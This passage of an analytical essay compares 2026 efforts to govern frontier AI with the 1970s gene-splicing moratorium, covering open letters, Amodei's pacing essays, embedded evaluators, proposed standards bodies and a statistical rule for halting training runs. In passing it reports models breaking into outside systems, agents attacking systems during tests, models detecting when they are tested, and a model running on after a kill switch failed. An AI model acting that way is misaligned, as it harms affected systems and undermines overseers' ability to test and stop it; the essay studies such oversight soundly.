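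The covering note, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), went out the same day, and the organisers invited other mathematicians to sign. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. The new signatures made the letter more visible but were little evidence of opinion within the Society, because supporters did not have to be Fellows. The original 42 signatories were about 2 per cent of the Society's roughly 1,800 Fellows, but a much larger share of its mathematicians.

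Other mathematicians had recently given governments rather different advice. On 2 June more than 150 professors signed the Leiden Declaration, warning governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). They worried that companies would use mathematics as advertising, and that AI systems would produce plausible proofs with hard-to-find mistakes. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) notes that the declaration also recommends that policymakers use expert advice to assess claims about AI.

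A mathematician could consistently sign both texts, and the Navier–Stokes result came after the first. But a minister who read them three months apart might well conclude that mathematicians had contradicted themselves. An academy could have helped by finding out how many of the Leiden signatories had changed their minds by September.

No public reply from the Royal Society was known by early December. Nurse may have privately answered the letter or passed it on to ministers. There were reasonable arguments for caution. The Straits Times reported that Bengio, at an event in New York five days after the letter, warned that if some people shout about AI's risks, others can shout too.

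The Society had also resisted pressure from scientists before. In early 2025, 3,494 people signed Occam's Typewriter's *An open letter to the President of the Royal Society* (2025) about Musk's fellowship. The letter argued that Musk had broken the Society's code of conduct, and cited his part in the Trump administration's treatment of American science. Musk, who owns one of the companies that the mathematicians were worried about, remains a Fellow.

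### Why the academies have not done more

One explanation is that the academies are capable but slow, and that nobody with the power to act asked them about frontier models. The record supports much of this. When Congress, the White House and the FBI asked about jobs, biological weapons and facial recognition, the Academies assembled qualified committees and produced careful reports. The study of AI in biology took about 17 months from the order to the report. Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth in the computing power used to train frontier models, and at that rate it would have grown about tenfold during those months.

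The Academies do not appear to have needed a government's permission to set up the Strategic Council, which deals with a subject they know well. The Royal Society did receive a request, from its own Fellows, much as the American academy had received one from biologists in 1973.

The other explanation is that the academies lack both expertise and the power to get their advice followed. The claim about expertise is unfair, given whom they have elected, although a member who left a company two years ago will know little about its latest model, and one who still works there has a conflict of interest. They do lack that power, but they never had any of their own. In 1975 it belonged to the NIH, which has no counterpart in AI. Even if the Academies had worked faster and published an excellent report on testing frontier models in the summer of 2026, it would have gone to an administration that was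 threatening to stop their funding.

Britain is a fairer test, because its government wanted scientific advice on AI. It got that advice from its own AI Security Institute rather than the Royal Society. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He cited a letter from the institute, whose staff had warned that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Relying on the institute was reasonable, because it tests unreleased models and the Royal Society does not. But the institute is part of the government Burnham leads, and an academy could have told him whether scientists outside government agreed.

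King Charles, not an academy, brought the companies together, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs private conferences on international affairs, then arranged confidential talks. On 4 December the foundation published ten principles, with representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic present, according to Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*. Ditchley's director credited the King's "unique convening power" in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said it was up to engineers to put them into practice by testing and monitoring systems and making clear who is accountable for them. His academy had published its own guide to adopting AI sustainably that week.

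## Companies and their employees as conveners in 2026

The AI companies that sent representatives to the unveiling of the King's principles had already spent months calling on one another to act. Their models had broken into outside computer systems that summer, and many of their scientists feared more serious incidents. Outsiders had organised the open letters of 2023, but in July 2026 people who build frontier models began issuing their own warnings, as scientists who spliced genes had done in 1974.

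### The employees' letter of 28 July

Employees of rival companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. This could lead to what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which models design and train their own successors and each generation does it better than the last. AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) write in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that this idea is why many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology did.

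The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said competition put every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only for the means to slow AI down later, although Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described them as urging the government to slow it down.

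They did not define pacing either. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a reply from a forecasting group, takes it to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. The group thought it might be sensible to start with American rules and leave the international agreement until later.

The list had more than 1,200 names a day after publication, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. It included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. On the first evening, Andrew Trask counted 546 people from Anthropic, almost 10 per cent of the staff LinkedIn showed for the company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the shares as 3.3 per cent at OpenAI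 and 1.9 per cent at Google. LinkedIn's totals presumably include lawyers and sales staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google had not replied when CNN published its story. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, so the employees had not acted entirely apart from their employers. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

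The many signatories held different views on whether AI development needed to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Mowshowitz admired the wording because people could sign it without accepting any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought this was its main fault. He said that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

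### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed and argued for slowing down now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the recent break-ins had shown what badly behaved agents might do once they were more capable. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong. He believed that current models were strong enough, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

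He proposed three steps and said that companies need not take them strictly in order.

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outside testers continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
- Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
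- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, where they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the second step, an agreement among competing companies to slow down together, would need an exemption from the US government because it might break competition law. Infobae objected that Anthropic had promised to let others watch it but not to slow down on its own, which was a fair reading in September.

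Altman said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had already called for an international standards body, also expressed support.

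The two governments that mattered most were hostile. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's development of AI. The charge had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China.

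The same month, 22 academics and company scientists published a joint paper on an intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel of 2008–09 had doubted would happen. Mixed authorship has an advantage over an employees' letter because company scientists can draw on their experience with unreleased systems, while their academic co-authors do not depend on selling them. But co-authors choose one another, and this group could not establish what the rest of the field thought.

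### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic announced its arrangement with the testing group METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks at the company, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

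Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, according to a person who knew about them. By 19 November, OpenAI had brought in what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*). In December he wrote that neither company was giving the full employee-like access it had promised (Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

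On 30 November, days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next system. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that staff could protect the model's weights better and work on its behaviour. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

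The company is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make the next generation more capable, though they may use it for safety and security research once they judge it safe. The delay gives people time to study the model before researchers use it to design a successor.

Amodei wants Congress to turn these experiments into law for every frontier company.

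| Subject | What Anthropic did by itself | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Six METR staff inside the company | Employee-like access at every frontier company |
| Using a new model to build the next | A 14-day wait, on trial | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Training a new model | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Power for an agency to block training when safety lags behind capability |
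| Testing | Its own tests and chosen outsiders | Tests by government or licensed third parties, with power to stop a release |

The wait required by law would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. Amodei would rather set capability thresholds than cap computing power, but he proposed no threshold values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Despite the delay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that same month, and OpenAI and Google also released new models. Anthropic then paused further general releases of frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Any bill will probably have to wait for the new Congress, which the Democrats will control from January 2027, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

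### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump had rejected a slowdown, but he was willing to sign a statement on safety with the companies. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined him in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now wanted federal agencies to use for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company promised to set up:

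- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. However, Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord has no common auditor or testing method and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment at most. The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" to put the steps into law as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point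 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may build, which was the subject of the July letter. The AI incident hotline that the White House agreed with China, also in September, comes closer to the international effort the employees wanted. Amodei welcomed the accord as a step towards embedded evaluators across the industry, but two months after it he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

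### Compared with 1974

Paul Berg and his ten co-signatories were also the people closest to the work, and they too spoke before anyone had proven that gene splicing caused harm. The two cases have less in common after that.

| | Gene splicers, 1974 | AI companies' staff and executives, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Universities and non-profit institutes | Companies that sell frontier models |
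| Power to stop the work | Yes, in their own laboratories | Chief executives only, and only in their own companies |
| Who received the call | The National Academy of Sciences, which endorsed it, and the NIH | The US government, without any scientific body in between |
| What followed | An immediate halt to two kinds of experiment, a meeting within seven months and interim federal rules the next day | After four months: a voluntary accord, evaluators at two companies and one delayed training run |

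Four months after the Berg letter, the biologists had no rules either, so it is too early to fault the AI researchers for lacking them. But the biologists did have a halt that outsiders could describe exactly, and an international meeting to prepare. The employees who signed in July named no activity to stop and set no date for a meeting. Most could not have halted a training run, and if one resigned in protest, colleagues could continue it.

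Amodei's six-week delay is the closest parallel to Berg's postponement of his own experiment in 1971. Berg's rivals later agreed to wait too, but no rival is known to have matched Amodei's delay. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a lead.

The lack of a neutral body may have mattered more than the lack of a halt. The Academy's endorsement had protected the Berg letter from the charge of impulsiveness. In September the mathematicians had at least written to an academy, the Royal Society, but the companies' employees took their request straight to the White House.

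The administration did have power over AI companies. By July it had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and had forced OpenAI to delay another, with few published rules, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The NIH had used its control of grants to enforce a text that scientists had debated and voted on. No comparable text existed for AI in 2026, so officials decided case by case.

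### Informed warning or self-interest

One reason to take the companies' scientists seriously is that they work with models months before outsiders see them. Another is that many of them would lose money in a slowdown. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises the companies, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning people ought to heed. A six-week delay by a company that had just joined the stock market is also better evidence of sincerity than a signature. A year earlier, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) had similarly judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

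He was answering David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had accused Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bending the rules in its own favour. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, made a similar charge against Amodei's second essay. He argued that rules for frontier companies favour those that can afford many lawyers, and that these companies would write the rules and shut newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to keep regulators honest.

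The charge is weak for small companies, because Amodei's proposals would exempt them. It is stronger for companies trying to catch up, which would have to meet the same requirements as the leaders with less money. It is strongest for rivals in China. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and measures against unauthorised distillation, which is training one company's model on the answers of another's. These would hurt competitors and do Anthropic little harm. But he also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they obeyed the rules. A company looking mainly for protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

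Warnings can also serve a company's commercial interest. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell this to the companies they turned down. This probably does make rivals behave better, as he intends, but it also helps Anthropic hire. Investors may take a warning that a product could soon surpass its makers as a promise of growth.

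The warning could be right despite the companies' mixed motives. The more practical objection is that companies are setting the terms on which others may check them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic decides which of its evaluators may publish without its permission. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. The biologists also drafted their own rules, but the NIH then took charge of them and could tighten them. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could end any of them without asking anyone.

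## What could give a scientific body authority over AI

Anthropic can end its safety experiments without asking anyone because no outside body has the standing to object. Since 2025, a Stanford researcher, a new learned society, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and a Canadian minister have each proposed a body that might one day have that standing. Each proposal would supply some of the six sources of authority that biologists had in 1975.

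### NeurIPS as the seat of consensus

Bommasani found no established process for forming consensus on AI policy, and in 2025 he suggested three that NeurIPS could try. He designed them as pilots that would need few resources, so the conference could drop the idea if they failed.

- A standing working group of leading researchers and policy specialists would meet through the year and present its conclusions at a special session of the December conference.
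- A dedicated track, for a single year at first, would publish papers that help people agree. These might be surveys of what scientists think, analyses of conflicting results, or if-then protocols, in which people who disagree about the future settle in advance what they would do if a particular ability appeared.
- A debate in the main programme would take up a question that divides researchers, and the organisers would survey attendees before and after the conference.

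Surveys may be more useful than debates. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing for their views on disputed questions and their guesses about their colleagues' views. The researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues trusted standard benchmarks or expected larger models to solve practical problems, which suggests that a field can be closer to agreement than its members think. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's eight weeks of discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe.

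Bommasani prefers NeurIPS to other conferences because it draws people from more branches of AI and often has a better reputation. He would limit it to questions that depend on expertise, such as which tests of a model to trust, and exclude broader political ones, such as whether governments should regulate AI now.

He expects many researchers to object that policy is not a scientific conference's job. He replies that NeurIPS already shapes scientific consensus through peer review, that it accepts papers on policy, and that its scope has always grown. A paper on collecting feedback from people in many cultures, which would have been out of place at the first conference in 1987, won an award in 2024. His reply answers the objection about subject matter but only part of the objection about politics, because a conference that needs visas for its speakers and money from sponsors has a lot to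 lose from a dispute with a government.

The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC brought them together. The comparison is weak, because climate scientists had a long record of temperatures to argue over, whereas AI researchers are arguing partly about systems that nobody has built. He argues more convincingly that people who disagree about fundamentals may still want the same measuring tools, and that they can agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, experts have largely accepted that they should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it, though they disagree about how large that risk is.

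The pilots would mostly require volunteers' time, and Bommasani does not give a budget. NeurIPS does not seem to have adopted any of them as of late 2026. If it did, the most likely failure would be producing a careful document that no company had to follow.

### A new society, or an academy with a new mandate

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Stuart Russell of Berkeley helped to found, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Bommasani thought the association might hold promise but it was too early to say what it would do. Such a society is cheap to run because it needs little more than dues, donations and an annual meeting.

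The association's weakness is likely to be its membership. Researchers who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated have little reason to pay to join, so governments might see its statements as representing one side of the laureates' dispute. It could reduce this problem by commissioning sceptics to write part of each report, but it would still have no power over companies.

A national academy already has the members and procedures such a body would need. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for giving one a new mandate over frontier models. The closest proposal is the Strategic Council that some of the US Academy's leaders suggested in 2024, which would have dealt with AI in science. A real mandate would have to come from a legislature. It would give the academy an ongoing question to answer and the right to see companies' test results in confidence, and it would require an agency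 to respond to the academy's advice.

American air-pollution law offers a precedent for requiring officials to respond to scientific advice. Since 1977 a committee of outside scientists has reviewed the national limits on common pollutants. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may reject its advice but must explain why. A similar rule for AI would require officials to explain publicly why they rejected scientists' advice, though it would not force an agency to halt anything.

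The cost depends on whether the academy only reviews evidence or also produces it. A single consensus study usually costs upwards of a million dollars. Testing models costs far more. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million. In the United States the plan would probably fail at the first step, because Republicans are hostile to the academies. Britain could try it more easily. Its government already tests models, so it would mainly need to let a committee of Royal Society Fellows see the results, provided the companies agreed.

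### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American standards body for frontier AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and rival companies, and wanted the body to open before the end of the year. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Fees from the industry fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

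Companies would at first voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release. The body's staff would test the models for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Most board members would come from outside the industry, including some Turing Award winners. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

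Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the industry leaders who supported Hassabis's plan, and Gold adds Altman and Musk. Amodei wanted a stronger body, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He proposed a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from its first day. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report, published three days after Hassabis's plan, that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

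The plan then lost its government component. On 15 September, OpenAI said that the largest companies were working on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the three companies meant to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A draft executive order that would have provided federal oversight had not won enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body would reportedly set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but nobody had explained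 how it would enforce the standards. As far as is publicly known, it had not launched by early December.

FINRA works because of government oversight. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to close. By contrast, an AI company could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules, which largely protects them from competition law. Rival AI companies that agreed on limits among themselves would not have that protection. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions and warned that seeking them could look like "moat digging".

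FINRA spends more than a billion dollars a year supervising over 3,000 firms. A body for a handful of AI developers would cost much less, and they could easily fund it, but their funding is also the main reason to doubt that it would be strict. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and planned to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He remains DeepMind's chair, so he is an interested party.

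### Canada's technology stability board

In September 2026, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, suggested an international board that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and collect incident reports, according to Riehl. His proposal goes further than the containment standards and incident registry that 400 scientists asked for two weeks later. Solomon has not published a detailed design or a cost.

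The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the leaders of the G20 group of large economies set up in London in 2009 after the banking crisis. It has a few dozen staff in Basel and no founding treaty. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, who agree on standards, such as how much extra capital the largest banks should hold, and apply them at home. Copying it would be quick and cheap. But the Board works because every member already has a regulator that can close a bank, and hardly any country has one that can stop an AI company. The European Commission could apply an international standard, but Canada itself would have to pass a law first.

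Britain could help the board gain international backing when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at a summit in Manchester that November, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. But the United States is also a G20 member, and it voted against a UN panel that could only write reports. A board without American members would have little power over companies that do most of their work in America, except where they want to sell abroad.

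### Levers that could replace the grant condition

The NIH could withhold funding, but the leading AI companies do not need government money. A scientific body would have to draw on some other form of power over them.

A legal right to inspect AI models comes closest to the FDA's authority over medicines. The European Commission has this right under the EU's AI Act and has been able to use it since August 2026. The United States has only a voluntary version. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told agencies to design a scheme in which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

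The American AI Security Act, a bill that the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make such reviews compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine whether a model could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without them if the agency missed its deadline. An intelligence agency would be poorly suited to convening scientists because it keeps most of its reasoning secret, but it could use tests that a scientific body had written in public.

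Mandatory audits would have AI developers examined by outsiders who do not work for the state. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the department could act against a model, by asking a federal judge to halt its release or use. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.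 No disclosed incident has yet done harm on that scale, so the judge would have to rule on the basis of a forecast.

On 3 December the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Somebody would have to check those auditors. Enron's accountants approved its books until shortly before it collapsed in 2001, and Congress then created a board to inspect accounting firms. A scientific body could oversee AI auditors in a similar way by deciding who is competent to evaluate a frontier model and what a proper evaluation includes.

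California's Senate Bill 53, the narrower law of September 2025 that followed the governor's veto, is in force, but it provides evidence and no power to stop anything. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A federal law could also remove requirements like these, as Anthropic's draft federal law would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

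Offering public computing power on conditions would be the closest copy of the NIH's method. The NSF could require everyone who uses its machines to follow a scientific body's rules on containment, and California's law set up a group to plan a public cluster, CalCompute, which could have the same requirement. These conditions would bind academics, who are not doing the work that worries people. Conditions on public benefits that companies want would reach further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would make tax benefits for data centres depend on efficiency and sustainability standards. A legislature could require safety tests in the same way, which would bind any company that wanted the tax break.

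Insurers could give a scientific body authority by refusing to cover AI developers that ignored its standards. Insurance has played this role before. In the 1890s fire insurers in Chicago paid a young engineer, William Merrill, to test electrical equipment, and his laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark manufacturers of electrical goods still seek. A law could also make cover compulsory for AI developers, as American law has done for nuclear power stations since 1957. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has few large ones. They can pool many small losses, but they cannot easily cover one catastrophe that bankrupts them all. Insurance would therefore work much better for ordinary failures than for the risks that Hinton and LeCun disagree about.

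Publication rules are the easiest source of authority to set up and probably the weakest. NeurIPS could refuse papers from any laboratory that did not report its containment failures, as medical journals refuse unregistered trials, and researchers who want to publish would put some pressure on their employers to comply. But a company can announce a new model on its own website instead.

American legislation could give a scientific body authority over AI, but not soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump could still veto whatever the new Congress passes. Incoming committee leaders have resisted even the idea of a select panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November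 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### A worked example: when should a test halt a training run?

The question of which test results should halt a training run resembles the one the biologists faced, because it concerns specific work that specific people are about to do. The table applies the steps of 1973–76 to this question.

| Step | Gene splicing | Halting a training run, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
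| People doing the work raise the alarm | Vote at the Gordon Conference, 1973 | Done: the employees' statement and Amodei's essays |
| A neutral body takes the question | The Academy turned to Berg, who chose a committee | Not done: the employees appealed to the US government |
| A committee names the work to stop | Two types of experiment, July 1974 | Not done: no joint letter names a test and a score |
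| Laboratories stop | A moratorium of about seven months | Partly: companies pause when they themselves see fit |
| Specialists draft a text and the field votes | Asilomar, February 1975 | Not done |
| An authority adopts it | NIH interim rules the next day, full guidelines in 1976 | Possible in the EU, no American agency with that duty |

The process stalls at the second step, before anyone has to agree about extinction. The companies have taken the fourth step on their own. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models that fell short of their standards. Without a common text, each company decides for itself which models fall short.

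A committee that took up the question would need to choose a test, a score, a moment in the run and a procedure for stopping. Suppose it wanted developers to halt if an AI agent, working inside a sealed test environment, attacked outside systems in more than, say, 1 per cent of trials. If the true rate of attacks is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n.

- With 30 trials and a true rate of 1 per cent, the chance of a clean result is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. The test would usually miss the problem.
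- With 300 trials, it is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A clean result would then be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.
- To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the testers would need about 3,000 clean trials.

More trials also produce more false alarms. If the rule is to halt after a single attack in 300 trials, a model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted limit, would have a 78 per cent chance of failing. The committee could allow one or two attacks before a halt, but it would then pass more dangerous models. Statisticians can calculate the exact probability of each error, but deciding which is worse is not a statistical question. These calculations also hold only if the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and some models can tell when someone is testing them.

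When to test a model is a separate choice. Bommasani lists thresholds among the subjects that need consensus and describes the trade-off. Developers can measure computing power reliably, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but computing power may be a poor guide to risk. Test scores are a better guide, but developers can't get them until there is a model to test. A committee could use both, with computing power determining when to test and the scores determining whether to continue. If developers tested every 10²⁶ operations, they would pause a run the size of Grok 4's about five times.

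The mechanism for stopping a model also needs testing. On 20 September, an automated kill switch failed during an incident, and the model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's round-up.

The NeurIPS working group or a willing academy could get past the second and third steps within months and at little cost, because either could appoint a committee right away. An academy would be the better choice because it has rules on conflicts of interest. The committee would still lack unpublished results unless Anthropic and its rivals let embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff, share them. A company might agree, if only because a common rule would also bind its competitors.

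Adoption would be harder in the United States. Hassabis's body and the NSA would both examine models shortly before release, when training is largely over. Anthropic's draft bill also concerns release and use, although Amodei has since asked for an agency that could block training. The European Commission could use existing law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to run evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", and Bommasani notes that scientists have not agreed on what that is. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, also asks companies to define their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to continue development. If a respected committee published a halting rule, the EU's scientific panel could advise the Commission to treat it as the state of the art. The Commission could then judge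 the companies' criteria against it, at least for models they intend to sell in Europe.

### The candidates compared

The ratings below assume that each body works as its proposer hopes, except where a cell says otherwise.

| | NeurIPS working group | IASEAI | Academy with a new mandate | Hassabis's standards body | Canada's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised membership | Strong: the widest range of researchers | Partial: mostly people already worried | Strong: elected members | Fair: an expert board | Weak: probably officials |
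| Agreed procedure | Only for judging papers | Not yet known | Strong: consensus studies | Not yet written | Not yet negotiated |
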